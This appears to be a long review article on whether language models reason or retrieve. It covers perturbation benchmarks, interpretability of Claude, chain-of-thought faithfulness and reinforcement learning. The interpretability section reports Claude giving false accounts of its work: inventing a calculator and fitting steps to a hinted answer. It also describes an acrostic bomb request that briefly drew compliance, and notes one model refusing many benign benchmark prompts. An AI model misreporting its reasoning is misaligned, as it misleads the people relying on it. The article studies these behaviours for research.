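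The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* describes one of the team's examples from a commercial model, in which Google's Gemini worked out that 1776 was a leap year and then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. When the reporter tried the question, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered correctly. One question proves little either way, but such examples go out of date quickly.

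### Multiplication and kiwis

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) popularised the idea that language models stitch together familiar pieces. The researchers tested models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on the full written working did not help with the larger problems.

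To find out why, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph, with an arrow from each partial result to the results that depend on it. They then counted how often the pieces of each graph had appeared in the training data. The pieces were much more common when the model's answer was right. But part of this difference may come from the method, because the researchers looked up the steps the model wrote, and a wrong step can't appear in training data that contain only correct working.

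It is harder to explain away their finding that 82.3% of the correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplications, a size missing from the training data, had at least one mistake in the working. The model also learned shortcuts, such as predicting the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers, which is always valid but gives only one digit of the answer.

Gallagher (2024), in a commentary also titled *Faith and Fate*, compares such models to search engines that recall roughly matching examples and join them together. But the commentary also cites McLeish and colleagues, who changed how a transformer represents each digit's position and found that it could then add much longer numbers than any in its training data. This result doesn't fit the comparison neatly, though the change helped much less with multiplication. Some of the failures on long numbers may therefore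 come from how the network represents digit positions.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied the same kind of test to word problems. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did, and 21 of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. For GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, the average drop in accuracy was negligible.

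The lower average is evidence of memorisation, but the variation in accuracy between sets of new versions, which they also found striking, is not. For one model, Gemma2-9B, the best and worst of the 50 sets differed by more than 12 percentage points. Each set had only 100 questions, so a system with a fixed 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically show a gap of about 18 points through luck alone.

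The best-known test by Mirzadeh and colleagues adds an irrelevant clause to a math word problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on questions like this fell for every model, by more than 65% in the worst case. The drop was also large for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. Giving the models eight worked versions of the same question without the extra clause barely helped most of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data.

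### How newer models do

Changing the numbers in a problem now makes little difference to good models. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) retested 14 model settings and added a harder change. They rewrote each problem's story, for example turning a spreading plague into a spreading rumour, but kept the calculation and answer the same. The table shows how many percentage points some of the models lost compared with the original questions.

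| Model | New names and numbers | New story | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.4 | 6.8 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.9 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 1.3 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.1, minimal effort | 2.2 | 4.7 | 11.3 |

For every model in the table except Llama 3.1 405B, the combined change lowers scores by more than the two separate changes added together, as we would expect if familiarity still helps. However, when three older models all got a rewritten question right or all got it wrong, Singh and colleagues kept it only if its wording fell within a middle range of similarity to the original. This filter removed many easy questions, so it may account for some of the drop. The researchers also point out that models can memorise published test questions, so steady scores on GSM-Symbolic may overstate how general the newer models are.

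A model may also have trouble reading an altered problem. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) distorted problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as spelling words backwards, writing the text in a zigzag, or alternating the words of two problems. They told the model how to undo each distortion. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly handled these, but Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts. Averaged across the distortions, the accuracy of models that anyone can download fell by up to 54%, although the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model ran out of tokens.

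Ordinary typing errors can still make a model less accurate. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's score on 100 GSM8K questions fell from 97% to 82% under the worse kind of error, and from 96% to 73% in thinking mode. With so few questions, the gap between 82% and 73% could be chance, but both drops are too large for that. The same model coped with words spelled backwards in a test by Golikov and colleagues, possibly because they gave it the decoding rule and a very high reasoning setting.

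### Right answers from the wrong rule

All these tests check for wrong answers, but a model can also get the right answer by a method that wouldn't work on other problems. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute looked for such methods with ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles in the style of Chollet's ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Beger, Yi and colleagues asked models to state the rule as well as apply it (*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, 2025).

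On 480 puzzles presented as grids of numbers, o3 got about 76% right and people got 73%. But about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a stated rule that was wrong, or that fitted the examples but missed the intended idea. The figure was about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7% for people.

In one puzzle, the solver must pick the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This gives the right answer only because the puzzle happens to represent colours with digits, and it could have failed if the designers had numbered them differently.

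Beger and colleagues checked that the stated rule matched the answer grid in over 90% of the cases they examined, so the rules are probably a fair guide to what the models did. The comparison with people is less reliable, because people worked from coloured pictures while the models worked from digits, and about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. A solver working only from digits has no obvious reason to ignore their order. Claude's rule also chains several dependent steps, so it is better evidence that models tend to use different rules from people than that they can't reason.

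The pattern reversed when the models saw pictures instead. o3 produced the right grid for only 29% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40%. A model's score may therefore understate or overstate how well it grasps the rule.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, made 1,600 new puzzles of this kind with ten test grids each, so that a lucky shortcut would be less likely to work on all ten. The best of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. But every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

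If the errors had been spread randomly over all the grids, only about 1% of puzzles would have had ten correct answers. The models therefore seem to have a reliable rule for some puzzles. On the remaining puzzles, Qwen3.5-27B still got more than half the grids right, which suggests that its rules for them are partly correct or hard to apply. Mondorf and colleagues found that the models' internal activity was similar for puzzles that used the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, even when the puzzles otherwise differed greatly.

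### When training produces a rule

A network can appear to have memorised its training data and then learn the rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained networks on small sets of examples generated by an algorithm. Some networks got the training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training on the same examples, they got all the new ones right too. Smaller datasets needed longer training. A network's accuracy on new examples when it first masters its training data can therefore be a poor guide to what it will eventually learn.

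Dziri and colleagues tried the same thing with multiplication. They kept training GPT-3 long after its accuracy on familiar sizes had stopped improving, but saw no improvement on larger numbers. Training the version without written working cost $50,000. They suspect multiplication was too hard for the effect to appear, and say the method would be inefficient even if it eventually did.

Grokking also seems to have limits when a network has to combine facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), transformers learned to combine two facts without writing out intermediate steps, but only after very long training. They could then combine new pairs of facts if each fact had already appeared in another combination, but never facts that had appeared only on their own. Their success depended on the proportion of combined facts in the training data, not the total amount of data.

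*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) disputes that the late jump in accuracy is a sign of general reasoning. It presents evidence that networks follow the same internal route before and after the jump, and that the extra training only connects more memorised facts to that route. Transfer to new facts remained limited. With enough combined examples in the data, ordinary training did just as well.

The same work suggests that the limit arises because the later layers of a transformer have to use a fact that the earlier layers have just retrieved, but have not learned to recognise it in the form they receive. A chain of thought might avoid this problem, because the model reads the first fact back in as ordinary text. If so, the failures of these networks are stronger evidence about models that answer in a single pass than about models that write out their steps.

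### What a failure proves

People fail tests of this kind as well. Chess masters lost their advantage in remembering positions when Chase and Simon placed the pieces randomly, and many people who can state the rule for even numbers still mistake 798 for an odd number. It is reasonable to conclude that chess masters rely partly on familiar patterns, not that they don't know how the pieces move. The same applies to a model whose score drops a few points when a problem about a plague is rewritten to be about a rumour.

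A failure on an altered problem is stronger evidence that a model is matching familiar cases if the change doesn't make the problem harder. Larger multiplications need more steps, so occasional slips would lower accuracy even if the model followed a general procedure. An irrelevant clause makes the solver decide what matters, and someone used to school maths might assume that every number is needed. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that changing the names would not affect a schoolchild who really understood the maths, but they offer no data from schoolchildren.

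The "shift, shift" test is much easier to interpret, because it was no harder than the problems the models had mastered and used only familiar operations. The models failed it almost every time, which is strong evidence that they had not learned to apply the operations in general. There is no comparable result for the best large models, whose scores drop only a point or two when the names and numbers change.

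*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad et al., 2025) proposes a stricter test. Under this test, a model can reason if it keeps its accuracy on problems whose simplest solution is more complex than that of any problem in its training data. Solution complexity is different from input length, since a short logic puzzle can take many steps and a long row of identical letters can be trivial.

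They argue that more data alone can't produce this ability, because someone can always devise a more complex problem. That doesn't follow, since a finite set of examples can be enough to teach a rule that covers infinitely many cases. Their test is also hard to apply to a commercial model, because outsiders would need to know the most complex problem in its training data.

Testing people on the same material is easier, but researchers have rarely done it. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the models' shortcuts if they saw the puzzles as digits, and that nobody has tested this. So the gap between 27% and 7% may be due as much to the difference between digits and pictures as to the difference between models and people.

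## What happens inside a model while it writes out its reasoning?

To find out how a model had solved a puzzle, Beger and colleagues asked it to state its rule. But a stated rule is only more text, and the model may have solved the puzzle another way. A more direct method is to change something inside the network and see whether the answer changes as expected.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic. Single neurons in such a model are hard to interpret because each usually has several unrelated functions, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate parts of the first, using 30 million "features". Only a small share of these are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features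 strengthened or weakened which others. The graph describes the imitation, so they tested it by altering the same features in Claude itself.

### Two facts in one pass

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude continues with "Austin". The graph showed that it got there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, rather than by recalling a single memorised fact about Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital, and together these favoured "Austin". All this happened in one forward pass, before Claude had written anything.

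Lindsey and colleagues then altered the features:

- Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. Claude named other state capitals instead.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Claude continue with something that wasn't a capital.
- Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, made Claude answer "Sacramento".

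The California result is the hardest to explain as memorisation. If Claude had only stored one fact about Dallas, there would have been no separate representation of Texas to replace. But the graph also contained direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so Claude seems to use a remembered association and a two-step inference at the same time.

The two-step route also isn't fully general. The researchers sometimes had to intervene more strongly to change the answer, in cases where the replacement wasn't a US state. A strict rule would apply equally to anything that has a capital. The route seems to work best with the kind of thing that usually appears in that position, as we would expect from fuzzy matching.

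A forward pass can therefore be a short chain of pattern matches, with later layers working on the results of earlier ones. The fixed number of layers limits the chain's length, so some longer problems need written steps.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude worked out 36 + 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, rather than by adding the columns and carrying. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "about 92". Another group handled the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" led to "ends in 5". Together these gave 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

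This is a small example of fuzzy matching producing an exact answer. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to identify the right one. Finding the last digit takes a table of only 100 facts. But for two twenty-digit numbers, the estimate would still have to be off by less than 5, so it would have to be almost exact. Written column addition avoids this problem because each step adds only two digits and any carry.

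When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, Claude confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the estimate but added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91, so the description of two neat pathways is a simplification.

The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in text that looks nothing like a sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Claude predicted the publication year by, in effect, adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Such features can also supply an intermediate result. In (4 + 5) × 3, the features for 4 + 5 favoured "9" as the answer, but they also fed into other features that used the 9 in the multiplication, and Claude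 answered 27. This reuse is good evidence that Claude had not simply memorised each case.

Nikankin and colleagues had already described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics" in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They classified individual neurons by the answers they make more likely, such as results in a certain range or with a certain pattern of digits. On this account, no single neuron computes the sum, but many partial clues combine to produce the right answer. The findings about Claude broadly agree. Still, "without algorithms" is a little strong, because combining a rough estimate of the sum with an exact last digit is a procedure, though one with a limited range.

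### Symbols made of numbers

Other researchers have found mechanisms that look more like rules. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, picks up an abstract rule from examples. Suppose a prompt contains "cup lamp cup", "tree sock tree" and then "moon fish". The next word should be "moon". They describe three stages, each carried out by different attention heads:

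- Heads in early layers turn the words into variables according to how they relate to each other, so that each example becomes A B A.
- Heads in middle layers continue the pattern of variables, and predict that an A comes next.
- Heads in later layers look up what A stands for in this case, and produce "moon".

The middle stage does the same thing whatever the words are. Fodor and Pylyshyn said association could not guarantee this kind of generality, but this network seems to have learned it.

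McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for symbols in a wider range of models. Their co-author Paul Smolensky had also worked on the 1986 chapter with Rumelhart. The paper starts from the "John loves Mary" problem. Suppose a network represents "cats" as (1, 0) and "dogs" as (0, 1), and adds up the words to represent a sentence. If we ignore the verb, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to (1, 1), so the sum doesn't show which animals are doing the chasing.

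In 1987 Smolensky proposed a solution called a tensor product representation. Each position in the sentence also gets a list of numbers, such as (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Multiplying every number for a word by every number for its position gives a small grid, and the network adds the grids together. "Cats chase dogs" then becomes

| | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| cats | 1 | 0 |
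| dogs | 0 | 1 |

while "dogs chase cats" has its 1s in the other two cells. The general formula is

representation = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where fᵢ is the list for a word, rᵢ is the list for its position, and ⊗ is the multiplication just described. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so a person looking at the raw numbers would see no pattern.

McCoy and colleagues found that this formula closely fits how seven of today's language models represent lists and sentences, although nobody built it into them. They tested it most thoroughly on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what a short program returns, and three ways of rewriting a sentence. At every layer, they replaced the model's internal representations of each problem with numbers calculated from the formula. On every task, the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage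 points of its normal level.

They could also edit a single part of a representation. In the sum −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the numbers for "3 in this position" and added those for "8 in this position". This should change the model's answer from −14 to −34, and edits like this worked about 98% of the time. In another test, they moved "polite" from the object to the subject of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model responded as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90%.

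In October 2026 Yale University's newsletter featured research by McCoy, probably this paper, judging by its subject and date. According to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compared the way language models grasp symbolic structure to a pointillist painting, in which only dots are visible up close but patterns emerge from further away.

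These edits are strong evidence that GPT-OSS keeps track of which word is in which position, and that its answers depend on this. They are weaker evidence about reasoning, because the formula describes how the model stores a problem, not how it builds these representations or how later layers use them to reach an answer. The researchers also had to decide in advance which positions to look for.

If words and positions are separate parts, the formula should also work for pairs it wasn't fitted to. To test this, the researchers fitted it again without some pairs, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence. It still did much better than chance on the missing pairs for almost every model, but not for GPT-OSS on arithmetic. The exception may be because language models handle arithmetic with a collection of narrow heuristics, though the test can't confirm that.

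McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks are approximately symbolic, a view that Smolensky calls "limitivism". One result that supports this comes from a separate network they trained to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's internal representation of the final full stop. It reconstructed 71% of the sentences exactly from the model's own representations and 96% from the formula's version of them, although it had never trained on that version. The model's representations therefore look like a noisy copy of a tidier structure.

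A model with this kind of structure may still fail on new combinations. Earlier research found that networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" was only ever the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks may develop symbolic structure only for the combinations in their training data. That could also explain why the small models trained by Zhao and colleagues had learned both "shift" and "rotate" but failed on "shift, shift".

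### What the written words carry

The mechanisms described so far all work within a single pass. When a model writes a chain of thought, the next pass gets its information from the text. Critics of these chains often conflate three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false: that the text does not faithfully report how the model got its answer, that the model does not need the text, and that no reasoning took place.

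Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, explain how a model can depend on its written reasoning even when that text does not faithfully report how it reached its answer. They ask the reader to imagine someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of the work every ten seconds. In each interval, the solver can read the board and add one word. The solver would write down intermediate results, but not every calculation behind them, and might use private abbreviations. The solver would need the board to solve the problem, but an outsider could easily misread it.

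Their main example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

A program that finds 42 by this rule needs the five earlier numbers, but a reader can't tell from those numbers how it found 42. The program could also add 10 to each number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. The written sequence would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and a reader who assumed the program was calculating with those values would be wrong.

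This shows that a model could use words as a private code, but not that models usually do. Language models learn to use words from text written by people, so the simplest guess is that a model usually uses "14" in its chain of thought to mean 14. We can test this by replacing the 14 with 15. If the model uses the number as written, its next number will be 44 instead of 42. In a similar test, Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into the record of a conversation, and ordinary models went on to make more mistakes.

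Lindsey and colleagues found a case where Claude had to write a word before it could use it. A user asked Claude to put together the first letters of four words, which spelled "bomb", and explain how to make one. Separate features made Claude more likely to write different letters, but none represented the whole word. Claude combined the letters only by writing "BOMB", and then began to comply. Features for a dangerous request became strongly active only after it had also written a phrase about making a bomb, and it started to refuse in its next sentence.

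Text can also leave out a good deal. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers activated features for either "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, and in 70% of cases Claude ended the line with the word they had chosen. It had often written most of a line towards a word that wasn't yet on the page. (They found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined.)

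### When the written account is false

After Claude answered 95 to the sum 36 + 59, the researchers asked how it got the answer. Claude replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the features show that Claude used a different one. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process.

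That explanation came after the answer, so it was not a chain of thought. The researchers also looked at three cases where Claude wrote out its working first. In one, Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 and wrote that it was using the square root of 64. The graph showed that it was.

The other two cases involved the cosine of 23,423, which Claude could not calculate directly. In one, Claude claimed to have used a calculator, though it didn't have one, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. In the other, the user said that the final answer should be 4. Claude's next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for dividing by 5, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. Changing the user's suggestion changed Claude's answer in this case, but not in the square root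 problem.

The false working still had some effect on what came next. Claude had to multiply a number by 5, and it wrote one that would lead to 4. The text was unfaithful because Claude chose the number to fit the answer but presented it as the result of a calculation.

We can't tell from three cases how often this happens, and Lindsey and colleagues picked them because their method worked on them. The method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try. It also doesn't explain why attention heads attend to one part of the text and not another, so the graphs could not show why Claude used the hint. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also not a reasoning model. Wang (2026) notes in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that in some studies that plant hints in the question, reasoning models mention the hint more often than ordinary models do, but still far from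 always.

### Replacing and removing the steps

Removing a model's written steps is the most direct way to test whether it needs them. In 2024 Pfau, Merrill and Bowman of New York University replaced the chain of thought with meaningless filler tokens, in this case strings of dots. Quanta Magazine reports that the dots could work in place of readable text. Wang writes more cautiously that on some tasks the dots could partly replace the text and keep much of the benefit.

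Dots can help because the network does some computation at every token, whatever the token is, and later passes can use the results. A row of dots therefore lets the model do more computation before it answers. But the dots are the same for every problem, so they can't record an intermediate result as a written carry does. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes do useful work without writing readable steps.

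In 2025 Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct steps with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. When the group trained a model only on correct steps, it still sometimes wrote invalid ones, even when its final solution was correct. These results are good evidence that a correct answer doesn't guarantee valid written steps.

The test with irrelevant steps is harder to interpret. Levy and colleagues describe work of this kind as training models to produce irrelevant text and still answer accurately. This training favors methods that don't depend on the text's content. The model's success shows that the task doesn't require meaningful steps, but a model trained on meaningful steps may still use them.

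In a 2025 study, researchers from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley examined open reasoning models on benchmark maths questions. Between 30% and 60% of the written steps had "minimal causal impact" on the answer, and removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. Weiyan Shi, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that chains of thought "may not be linked to the final output".

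The same figures mean that between 40% and 70% of the steps had more than a minimal effect. Some of the others may have been useful too. If a model works out a number and then confirms it by a second method, either step alone might be enough, so removing one changes nothing even though removing both could ruin the answer. Checking a result also has no effect when the result is already right. Separating useful backup from padding would require tests that remove several steps together, and tests on problems where the first attempt was wrong.

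Accuracy fell sharply when He and colleagues erased whole chains, so the text that remains after cutting half may still be necessary. The clearest evidence that models need the text comes from tasks where each step depends on the one before. In the cups problem, for example, small transformers could handle long lists only if they could read back their own intermediate results. The results with dots and with cups are compatible, because whether a model needs written steps depends on whether it can get the answer without recording anything on the way.

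This also affects how far people can trust a chain of thought. If a task is too long for the model to do without writing out steps, the intermediate results have to appear in the text, where a person or another program may be able to see them. Wang cites safety research in which chains of thought were easier to monitor when the harmful behavior required complex step-by-step computation. A model could still encode these results, as in the example of adding 10 to every number, but it couldn't leave them out.

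### Where the reasoning happens

Wang sets out three possible explanations for why a chain of thought helps: the meaning of the written text, the model's changing internal states, or just the extra computation, in whatever form. The results with dots favour extra computation, while systems that force the answer to depend on the written steps, for example by passing them to a separate solver, favour the meaning of the text.

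Wang argues that the evidence as a whole favours the view that reasoning happens mainly in a model's internal states. In some reasoning models, researchers can use these states to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model has finished writing the relevant reasoning. In other experiments, researchers improved a model's accuracy by adjusting a small number of internal features, without asking it for a chain of thought. Extra computation alone doesn't explain why adjusting those particular features helps.

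The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its argument, which defends internal states only as a "default working hypothesis". Wang also acknowledges that many of the studies changed the text, the internal states and the amount of computation all at once. In a language model, it is hard to treat the text and the internal states as competing explanations, because internal states produce each token and the next pass depends on the resulting text. The important steps for the Dallas question happen inside one pass, but an account of how the model works through a long list of swaps has to include the written arrangements to explain how it gets from one pass to the next.

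"Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!", a position paper from Kambhampati's group at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues against calling the text "thinking". Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that it makes little sense for a model to describe its reasoning before giving the solution, because the way these models learn makes describing the reasoning much harder than guessing the solution. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint about researchers who named parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He advised them to use a name like "G0034" instead, and then see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understood something.

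The false account of 36 + 59 shows why this advice about names is good, but it doesn't follow that no reasoning took place. Claude got from Dallas to Texas to Austin without writing anything, and changing the intermediate step changed the conclusion. That is a very short piece of reasoning in the process sense, and would still be if Claude had then explained it falsely. A chain of thought full of "therefore" is evidence of reasoning only once someone shows that its later steps depend on the earlier ones.

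Wang describes an experiment that would test this directly. Researchers would keep the amount of computation the same, change the meaning of one relevant step in the text, and see whether the final answer changes to match. Outsiders can do this with open models, but not easily with the strongest commercial models, whose raw reasoning is secret.

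## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning or make retrieval more reliable?

A language model trained only to predict text can sometimes write good reasoning. Reinforcement learning makes such a model much better at maths and coding. It might teach the model new ways to solve problems, or make it use more often the ones it already used occasionally.

### How the training works

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned from web pages and e-books. They gave it no worked solutions, only questions whose answers a program could check. Each training step went like this:

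- The software picks 32 questions.
- The model writes 16 attempts at each question. The prompt asks for reasoning and then an answer, but doesn't say how to reason.
- A program rewards each attempt for a correct answer, or for code that passes its tests, and also for using the required format.
- The software compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question.
- It adjusts the network's weights so that the better attempts become more probable and the worse ones less probable.

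The comparison uses the formula

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Leaving the format aside, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the question. The score applies to every token in an attempt, including false steps that happen to cancel out.

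Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. While working on one equation, the model stopped to write "Wait, wait" and went back over its steps. The researchers call this an "aha moment" and say the model developed this strategy by itself, since they never showed it how to check its work.

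The same paper gives reasons for caution. The word "wait" became common only after about step 8,000. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum answer length, and they report that accuracy and length both jumped then, so some of the change may have come from the higher limit. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The researchers say this let it produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from, which would mean that the training selected good reasoning the model could already write.

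### One attempt or many

To find out what a base model could already do, researchers let it try each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Averaged over the two problems, the results are:

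| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 9 | 52% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better on one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at nine.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing in maths, coding and problems with pictures, mostly with open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, changed on the maths problems it was trained on:

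| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% |

On new problems from the same collection, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. The losses are much smaller than the single-attempt gains, and most users want one good answer, so the trade is usually worthwhile. But if training had taught the model to solve many new kinds of problem, pass@256 should have gone up.

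The training loop helps explain the loss. The model solves problem A at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time, but problem B only 28% of the time. It therefore learns mostly from problems like A, and those habits may not suit B. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss to problems like B, which the base model solves only occasionally.

Yue and colleagues conclude that all the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model. Their evidence on which problems the models can solve is fairly good. One trained model solved 19 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, and its base model solved all 19 and four more. Their evidence about the paths themselves is weaker. They found that the base model was quite likely to write the trained model's answers, but they checked this for only two problems.

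They also tested distillation, which trains a small model to imitate chains of thought written by a stronger one. The distilled model beat its base model at every number of attempts. This shows that pass@k can detect new abilities when training supplies them, so the flat or falling curves after reinforcement learning aren't just an artifact of the measure.

### Lucky answers

A model with enough attempts can also get the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting it right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

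Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore count an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). They used another language model to judge the reasoning and checked some of its judgments by hand. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The difference was smaller on two easier sets of maths problems, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

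Luck probably doesn't explain the whole crossing. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in coding, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by accident. They also read the base model's reasoning on the hardest school maths problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25. For the hardest AIME problems, the figure was five of six, but the sample is tiny and the model was smaller than the one Wen and colleagues used. Wen and colleagues' judge was a small reasoning model, and may be biased toward reasoning written in a style like its own.

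Wen and colleagues also prove that this kind of training tends to make correct reasoning more likely on the training questions if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. The assumption is sensible, but they acknowledge that it can fail when a model regularly uses flawed reasoning that happens to give right answers. In their training run, the model learned to answer most of the easier questions correctly, but many of those right answers still came with flawed reasoning.

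### A few different choices

If training only strengthened the base model's existing preferences, we could imitate its effect by favouring the responses to which the base model already assigns the highest probability. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems. It brought no gain, although it had helped a little on an easier set of problems.

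They then generated text with the base model while running the trained model alongside it. Whenever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the software used the trained model's token. This happened for about 4% of tokens. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and this accounted for part of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the same word raised its accuracy to 13.2%. This looks more like retrieval than new reasoning, since "Alright" contains no information about the problem and probably steers the model towards a kind of text in which careful working usually follows. But the trained model's later choices mattered more, and adding words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce their effect.

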